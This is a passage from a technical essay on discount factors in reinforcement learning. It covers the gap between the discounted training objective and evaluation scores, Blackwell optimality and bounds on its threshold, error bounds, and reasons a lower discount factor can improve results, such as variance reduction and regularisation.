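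The problem is worse if each agent's test episodes use its own discount factor. At $k = 20$, the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ takes the immediate reward and scores 1. The agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ waits and averages 1.64 in its longer random episodes. The second agent appears better, but within the 12-step cap it earns nothing, while the first earns 1. Both agents are optimal under their own scores, so those scores can't be used to tell whether either discount factor is wrong.

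### Whether the discount factor belongs to the task or the method

Dewanto and Gallagher cite four earlier works on the mismatch between training and scoring. Van Seijen and colleagues formally define the metric gap, and Schwartz (1993) argues for average reward. The other two works are doctoral theses. Neither of the cited pages mentions geometric episode lengths. Both discuss the more basic question of whether $\gamma$ is part of the task or part of the method, and they lean toward opposite answers.

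Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, finds it somewhat surprising that researchers often treat the discount factor as given. Engineers and control theorists, by contrast, usually count anything absent from the real world as part of the solution. Van Hasselt also remarks that methods trained on discounted rewards often beat methods that explicitly optimise average reward, even when average reward per step is the score. If so, a mismatch between the two measures isn't enough reason to change how an agent trains, because real agents may lose more by learning poorly than by training on a different measure from the one used to score them.

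Van Hasselt also warns that a low discount factor can change the task. In the thesis's example, a cleaning robot that is almost out of fuel can earn a small reward by clearing some rubble. If $\gamma$ is too low, the robot clears the rubble and fails to reach its docking station in time.

Dabney (2014), in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, treats the discount factor as part of the task. Dabney objects that papers often use different discount factors for the same task, as if $\gamma$ were a setting of the algorithm. This confuses two aims: maximising the discounted sum, and maximising the undiscounted sum while using discounting to aid learning. Dabney says researchers should report performance on the original problem, not on the approximation they used to solve it.

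Taken alone, this rule fits the usual practice of reporting points when the original problem is to score many points in a game. But because Dabney regards $\gamma$ as part of the problem, the thesis concludes that the only consistent score is the discounted sum. This removes the metric gap by changing the score instead of the training. That makes sense when $\gamma$ represents something real, such as an interest rate. When $\gamma$ is artificial, changing the score has the same weakness as random stopping, because it makes the agent's choice at $k = 7$ correct by definition.

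Dabney's proposal often does not change the usual score. Seven of the 15 benchmark tasks the thesis recommends have $\gamma = 1$, so their discounted and undiscounted sums are the same. The other eight have discount factors from 0.8 to 0.99.

Dabney acknowledges that discounted scores can hide large differences between policies. If the goal is $t$ steps away, the difference between the best and worst policies' scores shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{t-1}$, which is about 0.00003 for a goal 100 steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$. The thesis therefore proposes reporting a policy's percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do worse. Percentiles make small differences visible, but they rank policies in the same order as the discounted sum, so they can't correct a wrong $\gamma$.

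Published results rarely show how large the metric gap is. Dabney surveyed 40 reinforcement learning papers from three leading conferences in 2013 and found that only 10% compared an algorithm with an estimate of the best possible performance. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far an agent falls short. Separating the metric gap from poor learning also requires the score of the policy that is best for the discounted objective.

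### Reporting both discount factors

Castro proposes a simpler remedy, in which papers state both the discount factor the agent uses in learning, $\gamma_{\text{train}}$, and the one the experimenter uses in scoring, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. A paper may list several values of $\gamma_{\text{train}}$, since some agents learn with more than one at once, but $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ must be the same for all the algorithms being compared. For Atari games, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ would normally be 1. Requiring a single $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ would prevent the misleading comparison at $k = 20$, in which each agent had its own test.

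Castro suggests that the mismatch may be desirable, because the undiscounted score can serve as a kind of separate test. Without a common score, there is no obvious way to rank two policies that are each optimal for their own discount factor.

The value of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ alone doesn't define the score, however. In the two-reward example with $k = 20$, the right choice is to take the 1 if the cap is 12 steps and to wait if it is 100, although $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is 1 in both cases. A paper should therefore state the cap as well. It should also say whether the average covers all of training or only the end.

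Varying $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of score. *SGR-OPSD* (2026) does this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The paper compares two ways of predicting which of two actions will lead to a higher return, one based on a graph of subgoals and the other on a teacher model. To judge the predictions, the researchers ran 3,840 independent continuations and calculated their returns with six values of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

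The graph was right for 49 of 60 pairs of actions when $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ was between 0.1 and 0.7, and for 46 of 60 at 0.9. The teacher was right for 28 to 30 pairs over the same range. Without a discount ($\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 1$), the return depends only on whether the agent succeeded, and not on how quickly. The two actions then tied in 29 of the 60 pairs, which left 31 for comparing the methods. The graph was right for 22 of these and the teacher for 16.

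### When the two measures agree

In some tasks, discounting changes the score but not the ranking of policies. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers tasks whose only reward is 1 for success at the end. If every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps, the discounted value is $\gamma^H$ times the probability of success. This factor is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest discounted value is also the most likely to succeed, and the metric gap is zero.

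Discounted value and test scores can rank policies differently when an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, because discounting favours early success. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 after 20 steps and another with probability 0.6 after 10 steps. At $\gamma = 0.95$ their discounted values are about 0.32 and 0.36, so an agent that maximises discounted value chooses the second, less reliable policy. A test score that counts successes would favour the first, provided the step cap is at least 20.

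Sometimes the designer wants the agent to finish quickly. Van Hasselt describes two ways to train an agent to leave a maze quickly. The designer can give a positive reward at the exit and use a discount factor below 1, or give a negative reward at every step and not discount. Van Hasselt says the optimal behaviour is the same in both cases, which is true when the length of each route is certain.

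When travel times are random, the two measures can rank routes differently. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, and another takes 2 or 20 steps with equal probability, an average of 11. An undiscounted penalty of 1 per step favours the first route. With a reward of 1 at the exit and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first route is worth 0.39 and the second 0.52, because the 2-step exit raises the average discounted value more than the 20-step exit lowers it. An experimenter who trains with the discounted exit reward and scores by the number of steps would therefore find a metric gap even without a step cap.

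### Three tasks with different best discount factors

Van Seijen and colleagues designed several tasks to see how the metric gap depends on $\gamma$ and described three of them, A, B and C. In each, an agent moves around a small map, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The score is the expected return within 12 steps.

In task A, the agent must accept a small negative reward to reach a large positive one later, and a high discount factor gives the smaller gap. Suppose the agent loses 1 at step 1 and gains 5 at step 9, for an undiscounted total of 4. The discounted value is $-\gamma + 5\gamma^9$, which is negative when $\gamma$ is below about 0.82, so an agent with a lower discount factor would rather stay where it is and earn nothing.

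In task B, training with a low discount factor gives a higher test score. The agent can collect a small reward and a large one, but has time for both only if it goes to the small one first. With a high discount factor, the best policy goes to the large reward first and runs out of time before reaching the small one.

A simplified version on a straight line shows how this happens. The small object is worth 1 and lies three moves to the left, and the large one is worth 2 and lies five moves to the right. An agent that goes left first reaches the objects on moves 3 and 11, for a return of 3. One that goes right first reaches them on moves 5 and 13, and because the cap is 12 moves, it earns only 2. The infinite discounted sum has no cap and depends only on the size and delay of each reward. Going right first brings the larger reward forward by six moves and delays the smaller one by ten, which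 gives a higher discounted sum at any discount factor between about 0.76 and 1.

The step cap isn't essential to this result. Van Seijen and colleagues report a similar pattern in task B when the score is the number of steps needed to collect all the objects. In the simplified version, going left first is also better by that score, because it takes 11 moves, compared with 13 for going right first.

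Task C adds wind, which has a 40% chance of moving the agent left at each step, whatever action it chooses. On a short route, the wind may blow the agent into a negative object. A detour reduces this risk but takes longer. An intermediate discount factor works best, but it still leaves a gap because the best policy for the score depends on how many steps remain.

Randomness matters because it can bring the agent to the same place at different times. Suppose that from some point a safe detour takes six moves and always earns 1. A shortcut takes three moves, and earns 1 with probability 0.6 or loses 1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The agent should take the detour with six or more moves left and the shortcut with three to five left. If the wind makes it arrive with at least six moves left in half of the episodes and only four in the other half, a policy that uses the clock averages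 0.6. Always taking the detour averages 0.5, and always taking the shortcut averages 0.2. No discount factor can close the 0.1 gap between using the clock and always taking the detour, because a policy that ignores the clock must make the same choice in both cases.

On the page that Dewanto and Gallagher cite, van Hasselt describes a 2009 reinforcement learning competition in which leaving time out of the state also caused trouble. The agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering for 6,000 steps, or ten minutes of simulated time. If it crashed earlier, it received a penalty that depended on the time remaining. No method based on value functions performed well. The only successful entries used evolutionary methods, which judged each policy by its total reward over a whole episode.

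## What does a wrong discount factor cost?

A discount factor that represents an interest rate is wrong if it doesn't match the true rate. An artificial discount factor has no true value, so it can be wrong only if it leads to a policy the user doesn't want.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a task where most people would agree on how to judge the agent. The agent can stay where it is and get a small reward at every step, or walk for $H$ steps without reward to a place where it gets 1 per step forever. Suppose the small reward is 0.01 and $H = 100$. Staying has a discounted value of $0.01/(1-\gamma)$ and walking has $\gamma^{100}/(1-\gamma)$, so walking is better only when $\gamma$ is above $0.01^{1/100}$, or about 0.955. An agent that maximises discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ stays, and gets a hundredth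 of the average reward it could have got by walking.

Geometric termination would hide this mistake, as it did in the choice between two rewards. If test episodes ended with probability 0.1 after every step, staying would score 0.1 on average and walking about 0.0003.

### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality is the usual standard for tasks without a deadline. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

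A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, but Blackwell optimality requires more than that. In a task where every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, every policy has an average reward of 0. A Blackwell-optimal policy in such a task has the highest expected return, and among policies with equal returns it is one that collects its rewards early.

Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with showing that the range of $\gamma$ splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout. The reasoning takes three steps:

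1. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. At any $\gamma$ below 1, at least one of them is optimal.
2. The discounted values of such a policy solve a set of linear equations, $v = r + \gamma P v$, where $r$ lists its expected rewards and $P$ its transition probabilities. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$.
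3. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Two policies can thus change places only finitely often as $\gamma$ rises.

Of the three routes in the first section, the first is best when $\gamma$ is below about 0.58, the second is best from there up to $10/11 \approx 0.91$, and the third is best above that, which makes it the only Blackwell optimal route.

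Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$, as the lowest threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the three routes it is $10/11$. Anyone who knew $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$ could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by running an ordinary algorithm for discounted value with any $\gamma$ above it.

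### Why raising the discount factor can make things worse

The loss need not shrink steadily as $\gamma$ rises towards the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a counterexample in which an agent chooses once among three actions and the task soon ends.

| Action | Rewards | Return | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 immediately | 1 | $\gamma \le 0.25$ or $\gamma \ge 0.5$ |
| $a_2$ | 6 after one step, −8 after two | −2 | $0.25 \le \gamma \le 0.5$ |
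| $a_3$ | 8/3 after one step, −16/9 after two | 0.89 | $\gamma = 0.75$ (tied with $a_1$) |

At $\gamma = 0.2$ later rewards count for very little, so the agent takes $a_1$, which also has the highest return. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the 6 counts enough to change its choice, but the −8 that follows counts too little to change it back, and the agent loses 3 points. At $\gamma = 0.6$ it takes $a_1$ again. Dewanto and Gallagher conjectured that Blackwell-optimal policies are never optimal in any of the lower intervals of $\gamma$, but taking $a_1$ is a counterexample because it is Blackwell-optimal and also optimal at $\gamma = 0.2$.

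The pattern can repeat any number of times, even with just two policies. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other leads through a fixed sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$. The discounted value of the sequence is a polynomial in $\gamma$. With enough terms, a designer can choose the rewards so that this value crosses 1, and the best action changes, at any chosen values of $\gamma$. Grand-Clément and Petrik plot a case where the best action changes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An experimenter who tries a few values of $\gamma$ therefore can't safely assume that intermediate values would give intermediate results.

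The example also shows how two easily confused definitions of the threshold differ. Action $a_1$ is optimal at every $\gamma$ from 0.5 upwards, and Dewanto and Gallagher use the symbol $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$ for this kind of threshold. But at $\gamma = 0.75$ an algorithm might return $a_3$, which is not Blackwell optimal, so the threshold is 0.75 under Grand-Clément and Petrik's definition.

### Why the threshold is hard to find

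Dewanto and Gallagher note that $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$ is difficult to determine even for someone who knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, and a learning agent usually has neither. The threshold also varies between tasks that look alike. In Denis's example, the threshold for a walk of $H$ steps is $0.01^{1/H}$, which is 0.63 for 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 and 0.995 for 1,000. If an experimenter picked $\gamma$ at random between 0 and 1, the chance of exceeding these thresholds would be 37%, 4.5% and 0.5%.

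Small changes in the rewards also move the threshold. If the second of the three routes gives a reward of 10.99 per step instead of 10, the threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.999. A $\gamma$ below this new threshold does little harm, because the agent that takes the second route loses only 0.01 per step. A threshold close to 1 therefore doesn't imply that falling below it loses much reward.

The threshold also depends on which policies the agent can represent, so changing an agent's design can change which discount factors are safe even if the task stays the same. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent with three policies in a task that pays 1 for success. Two of the policies always succeed, in three or four steps, and the third takes a two-step shortcut that may fail. Suppose the shortcut works 90% of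 the time, and the faster reliable policy needs a fourth step in 10% of episodes and the slower one in 90%. The Blackwell discount factor is then about 0.908. It rises to 0.946 if the agent can't represent the faster reliable policy, and falls to 0 if the agent can't represent the shortcut.

Even with $\gamma$ above the threshold, an agent that solves the problem only approximately may choose the wrong policy. In the 100-step walk at $\gamma = 0.96$, walking is worth 0.42 and staying 0.25, while being at the far end is worth 25. If an algorithm guarantees a policy whose value is within 1% of that maximum, or 0.25, of optimal, it may still return the policy that stays, which falls short by only 0.17. Denis shows that the same problem can arise at any level of accuracy if the walk is long enough.

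### How close to 1 the threshold can be

Since the exact threshold is so hard to find, Grand-Clément and Petrik looked for a value that is certain to lie above it. They assume that all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator $m$, and that no reward's numerator exceeds $r_\infty$ in absolute value. For a task with $|S|$ states they prove that

$$\gamma_{\text{Bw}} < 1 - \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \quad L = 2|S|\, r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}.$$

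The proof shows that the last discount factor at which two policies switch rank is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and that 1 is a root of the same polynomial. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last switch must be at least a minimum distance from 1.

For a task with 10 states, where all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.1 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the formula gives a safe discount factor about $10^{-553}$ below 1. The effective horizon is then about $10^{553}$ steps.

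Later work has improved the bound enormously. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, found smaller coefficients for the polynomials and measured only how close a root can come to 1, not how close any two roots can be. For the same 10-state task, their bound lies about $10^{-30}$ below 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, showed that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. They state the result as an interest rate, $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$:

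$$\rho_{\text{Bw}} \ge \frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $M$ is the common denominator of the probabilities and $W$ is the largest absolute reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers. In the 10-state task, $M$ and $W$ are both 10, and the safe discount factor is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ below 1.

There isn't much room for further improvement in the worst case. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task of the same size whose threshold is within $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ of 1. The agent can do nothing and earn nothing, or keep trying to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Each attempt incurs a penalty of 19 and requires nine successes in a row, each with probability 0.1. Reaching the state takes a billion attempts on average, so trying is better than doing nothing only if the agent's effective horizon is at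 least about 19 billion steps.

Few practical tasks are like this, and the bound can be far too cautious. The three routes fit into a deterministic model with 14 states. For this model, the formula of Allamigeon and colleagues gives a safe discount factor of 0.9999965, while the actual threshold is 0.909.

These bounds matter mostly for the theory of computation. Linear programming can solve a fully known task in polynomial time even with Grand-Clément and Petrik's extreme discount factor. But when an agent must learn from experience, Gaubert and colleagues note that the data needed by methods based on Q-learning grows with roughly the cube of the effective horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher add that limited numerical precision limits how large $\gamma$ can usefully be. When $\gamma$ is very close to 1, average reward dominates the computed values so strongly that smaller differences between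 policies disappear.

### What the standard error bound measures

How much does an agent lose if its $\gamma$ is too low? Dewanto and Gallagher quote a bound from 2008 for the error due to a discount factor below $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward:

$$\frac{(\gamma_{\text{Bw}} - \gamma)\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_{\text{Bw}})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{Bw}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) r_{\max}.$$

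The right-hand side is the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. For $\gamma_{\text{Bw}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $(100 - 10)\, r_{\max} = 90\, r_{\max}$. The largest possible discounted value at 0.99 is $100\, r_{\max}$, so the bound seems to allow the agent to lose up to 90% of that value.

The original theorem, from Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, bounds the difference between the optimal discounted values at any two discount factors, with each optimal policy evaluated under its own $\gamma$. This difference can be large even when the wrong discount factor doesn't lead the agent to worse choices. For example, if the reward is 1 at every step whatever the agent does, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the value from 100 to 10 and the bound holds with equality,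 but every policy is still optimal.

Petrik and Scherrer bound the policy's loss with a separate argument that requires nonnegative rewards. Under that condition, raising $\gamma$ can't reduce the value of any policy, so the policy optimal at 0.9 is worth at least as much at 0.99 as at 0.9. Its shortfall at 0.99 is therefore no larger than the difference between the optimal values at 0.99 and 0.9, provided that the agent solved the problem at 0.9 exactly.

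The analysis extends easily to rewards that can be negative, but the limit on the loss doubles. Adding $r_{\max}$ to every reward makes them all non-negative without changing which policy is best, and the largest reward is then up to $2r_{\max}$. Three small tasks show how different the two quantities can be. In the second and third, the agent chooses between seven good steps followed by a bad stretch that lasts forever, and seven bad steps followed by a good stretch that lasts forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers the good steps first.

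| Task ($r_{\max} = 1$) | Difference in optimal value, 0.99 against 0.9 | Loss at 0.99 from the policy that is best at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 per step | 90 | 0 |
| Good steps pay 1, bad steps pay 0 | 88 | 86 |
| Good steps pay 1, bad steps pay −1 | 86 | 173 |

The difference in optimal value stays within 90 in all three tasks, as the theorem requires, but the loss ranges from zero to almost 180. The bound of 90 therefore can't be used to predict the loss in a particular task, and with negative rewards the loss can exceed it.

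Using $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$ as the higher discount factor, as Dewanto and Gallagher do, creates another problem. In the last two tasks the choice changes at $\gamma \approx 0.906$, which is therefore the Blackwell discount factor. The formula then gives a bound of only 0.6, because the two policies are equally good at that threshold. Yet in the second task one policy stops earning after seven steps, while the other keeps earning forever.

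Denis's measure, Blackwell regret, has the same weakness. It compares an agent's policy with a Blackwell-optimal one, using the agent's $\gamma$ or the threshold, whichever is higher. Denis states that regret is always positive for an agent trained below the threshold. But in Denis's own example, staying and walking have equal value at the threshold, so an agent that stays has zero regret. To reflect the actual loss, a measure has to use whatever the user cares about, such as average reward or the return within a known time.

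### Experiments on sensitivity to the discount factor

Dewanto and Gallagher trained Q-learning agents with various discount factors $\gamma$ on GridNav-25 and scored them by average reward. In this task, an agent crosses a 25-by-25 grid to reach a goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other move. Its moves sometimes go astray, and it starts again after each success.

Agents with $\gamma$ below about 0.83 settled on suboptimal policies. At around 0.83, agents reached or came close to the best average reward, and did so faster than at higher values. Dewanto and Gallagher take 0.83 as an empirical estimate of $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$.

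But much of this effect probably comes from the difficulty of learning rather than from the metric gap. Every extra move loses a point and delays the goal, so if moves never slipped, the shortest route would have the highest discounted value at every $\gamma$ above 0, and the true threshold would be 0. Random slips could make the best move in some cells depend on $\gamma$, but the best policy would still reach the goal quickly. However, at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 40 steps from the goal, the values of good and bad moves differ by only a few trillionths of a point, which an agent learning from noisy experience could hardly detect.

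They also calculated how the threshold varies within three families of tasks. They changed the number of states in two families, a queue where the agent decides which customers to serve and a chain of states with a large reward at the far end. In the third, a task on a ring-shaped grid, they changed one of the rewards. The threshold moved in all three, and it followed no simple rule that would let someone reuse a good $\gamma$ from one task on another in the same family.

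Dewanto and Gallagher also examined the surface that a policy-gradient method searches for the best policy. In three tasks, they varied two parameters of a randomised policy and plotted the discounted value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the same scale as average reward. When $\gamma$ was near $\gamma_{\text{Bw}}$, the plot already looked much like that of average reward, and the resemblance grew as $\gamma$ approached 1.

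Well below the threshold, the highest point was in a different place, and the policy with the best average reward was only a local peak. A method that gets stuck on that peak would then do better for the user than one that finds the global maximum. The plots cover only two parameters at a time, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is in large neural networks.

### When a deadline makes a high discount factor wrong

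Blackwell optimality assumes that the agent has unlimited time. If the experimenter stops each episode at a step cap that the agent's learning metric doesn't account for, a $\gamma$ close to 1 can be the wrong choice, as with the agent that would wait up to 68 steps for a reward when episodes lasted only 12.

The same happens in the 100-step walk if episodes end after 50 steps. An agent with any $\gamma$ above 0.955 starts walking and earns nothing, while one with $\gamma = 0.9$ stays and earns 0.5, the best possible return. Walking is better only if episodes can run for at least 102 steps.

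If the deadline is part of the model, so that the discounted sum also stops there, walking has a value of 0 at every discount factor, and the agent stays even at $\gamma = 0.999$. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in this setting every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest undiscounted return. With a fixed number of steps, discounted value is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so it approaches the undiscounted return as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A policy that is best at every $\gamma$ just below 1 therefore can't be worse than another at 1.

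Bringing $\gamma$ closer to 1 therefore reliably closes the metric gap only if the agent optimises over the same period as the test and knows how many steps are left.

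## Why can a lower discount factor still score better?

In Tetris, a completed line is worth the same whenever the player completes it, so the natural discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. Petrik and Scherrer trained a Tetris player with approximate value iteration and scored it by the number of lines it removed per game. The player removed about 4,000 lines with $\gamma = 1$ and slightly more than 20,000 with $\gamma$ from 0.84 to 0.88.

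When a lower $\gamma$ improves the score, the improvement must come from reducing how far the policy the algorithm finds falls short of the best policy for its learning metric. The other part of the loss, the metric gap, is already zero at $\gamma = 1$, because the player trains on the same total that determines its score. Lowering $\gamma$ can only leave the gap at zero or widen it. Practitioners discount mainly to reduce the shortfall.

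### How the total loss can fall

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the score is the undiscounted return. The agent first chooses between action A, which brings an extra reward of 1 after five steps, and action B, which brings nothing extra. Every step also gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent tries each action in ten episodes and picks the one with the higher average discounted return. It then chooses between two rewards that it knows exactly, 1 at once or 1.1 after ten steps.

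| $\gamma$ | Metric gap | Expected loss from noise | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The metric gap comes entirely from the second choice, where every discount factor in the table except 1 favours the immediate reward. The noise affects only the first choice. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the extra reward from A counts for 0.59 instead of 1. This is a bias, but discounting also shrinks the noise from later steps, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls from 4.5 to 1.0. The agent then picks A 72% of the time, compared with 59% at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the extra reward counts for only 0.03, and even the reduced noise hides it.

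More data would reverse the result. With 1,000 episodes per action, the total loss is about 0.01 at $\gamma = 1$ and still 0.10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Contraction

Discounting also helps algorithms that compute values by repeated sweeps. Each exact sweep applies the Bellman operator, which replaces every action value with the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the best next action. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $D$ in any entry, their best next values also differ by at most $D$. Averaging over next states can't increase this difference, so after the sweep the two sets differ by at most $\gamma D$. A sweep leaves the true optimal values unchanged, so it reduces the largest error in any other set of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

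With rewards between 0 and 1 and estimates that start at zero, the initial error is at most 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Getting it below 0.01 takes at most 66 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$, this argument doesn't guarantee that the error will shrink.

Contraction also limits how far errors accumulate. If each sweep adds a new approximation error of at most $e$, the total error in the values settles at no more than $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10e$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $100e$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The standard bound on the resulting policy's loss, $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$, rises from $180e$ to $19{,}800e$ over the same range.

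Petrik and Scherrer added this bound to the previous section's bound for a wrong discount factor. In their example, the true discount factor is 0.9, the largest reward is 10, and each sweep adds an error of up to 1% of the largest possible value. The combined bound is lowest, at 69, for training at $\gamma \approx 0.77$. At 0.9 it is 180, which is uninformative because no policy in this task can lose more than 100. Petrik and Scherrer prove that such bounds are very loose near $\gamma = 1$ and conclude that they don't fully explain the Tetris result.

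### Sparse rewards

Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris arrive only occasionally, while approximation errors arise at every step. Lowering $\gamma$ may therefore remove a lot of error while sacrificing little value.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every tenth step, starting with the first, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the discounted value of its rewards by 8.9. The reduction is 90 if the reward comes at every step. If approximation error can lower the agent's return by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same change in $\gamma$ reduces that bound by $90\varepsilon$ in both cases. The lower discount factor therefore gives the better guarantee when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.1 with the sparse rewards, but only when it is above 1 with the frequent ones. Petrik and Scherrer prove a general version for rewards of 0 or 1 that come no faster than one every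 $q$ steps, with a separate allowance for early rewards.

A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Assuming a true discount factor of 0.99, Petrik and Scherrer calculate that lowering the discount factor by at least 0.1 should help when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 or more. This condition is very demanding because it allows an approximation loss of 40 at $\gamma = 0.99$, about the entire discounted value of completing a line every 2.5 pieces. The theorem makes it plausible that a lower discount factor helps, but it doesn't account for a fivefold improvement.

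### Fewer policies to choose from

When an agent plans with a model it has estimated from data, a lower discount factor can keep it from overfitting to chance patterns in the data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) fixes the states, actions and rewards, and counts the policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

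At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one such policy if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. As $\gamma$ rises, the set gains policies and loses none. This can be proved by slowing the task down. For example, a policy that is optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$ is also optimal at $\gamma = 0.99$ in a version of the task where the agent stays put with probability 0.909 at each step. Unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state, the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

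Jiang and colleagues then bound the loss of an agent that plans with $\gamma$ while its score uses a higher discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. If the agent has $n$ samples of every state–action pair and knows the rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

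Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, no reward is negative, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies in the set. The first term is the loss from planning with $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so an intermediate $\gamma$ can minimise the sum.

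The formula is too loose for choosing $\gamma$ in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and 95% confidence, its second term stays above the largest possible loss until the agent has roughly 250,000 samples of every state-action pair.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and scored policies at $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. For each task, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with it at 11 discount factors, and tested each resulting policy in the true task.

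In a typical task the loss was U-shaped in $\gamma$, and the best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data. Averaged over all the tasks, the best $\gamma$ remained well below 0.99 even with 50 runs. Random transitions probably favour low discount factors, since the effects of an action fade within a few steps and ignoring the distant future adds little to the loss.

No single $\gamma$ was best for every amount of data, but choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation (planning with one part of the data and testing on another) came close to the best fixed choice at each size. Similarly, the best search depth for a planner that searches ahead by simulation was intermediate and increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

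### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for algorithms that learn by bootstrapping. Let $V(s)$ be the estimated value of state $s$ and $\gamma_e$ the discount factor that the task calls for. The error that drives an update with a lower $\gamma$ is

$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right].$$

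The last term in the brackets pulls the estimate towards zero, just as a penalty of $\lambda V(s)^2$ with $\lambda = (\gamma_e-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ would. For example, learning at $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the same updates as learning at 0.99 with rewards 10% larger, a step size 9% smaller and a penalty of $0.05\,V(s)^2$. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to prevent overfitting.

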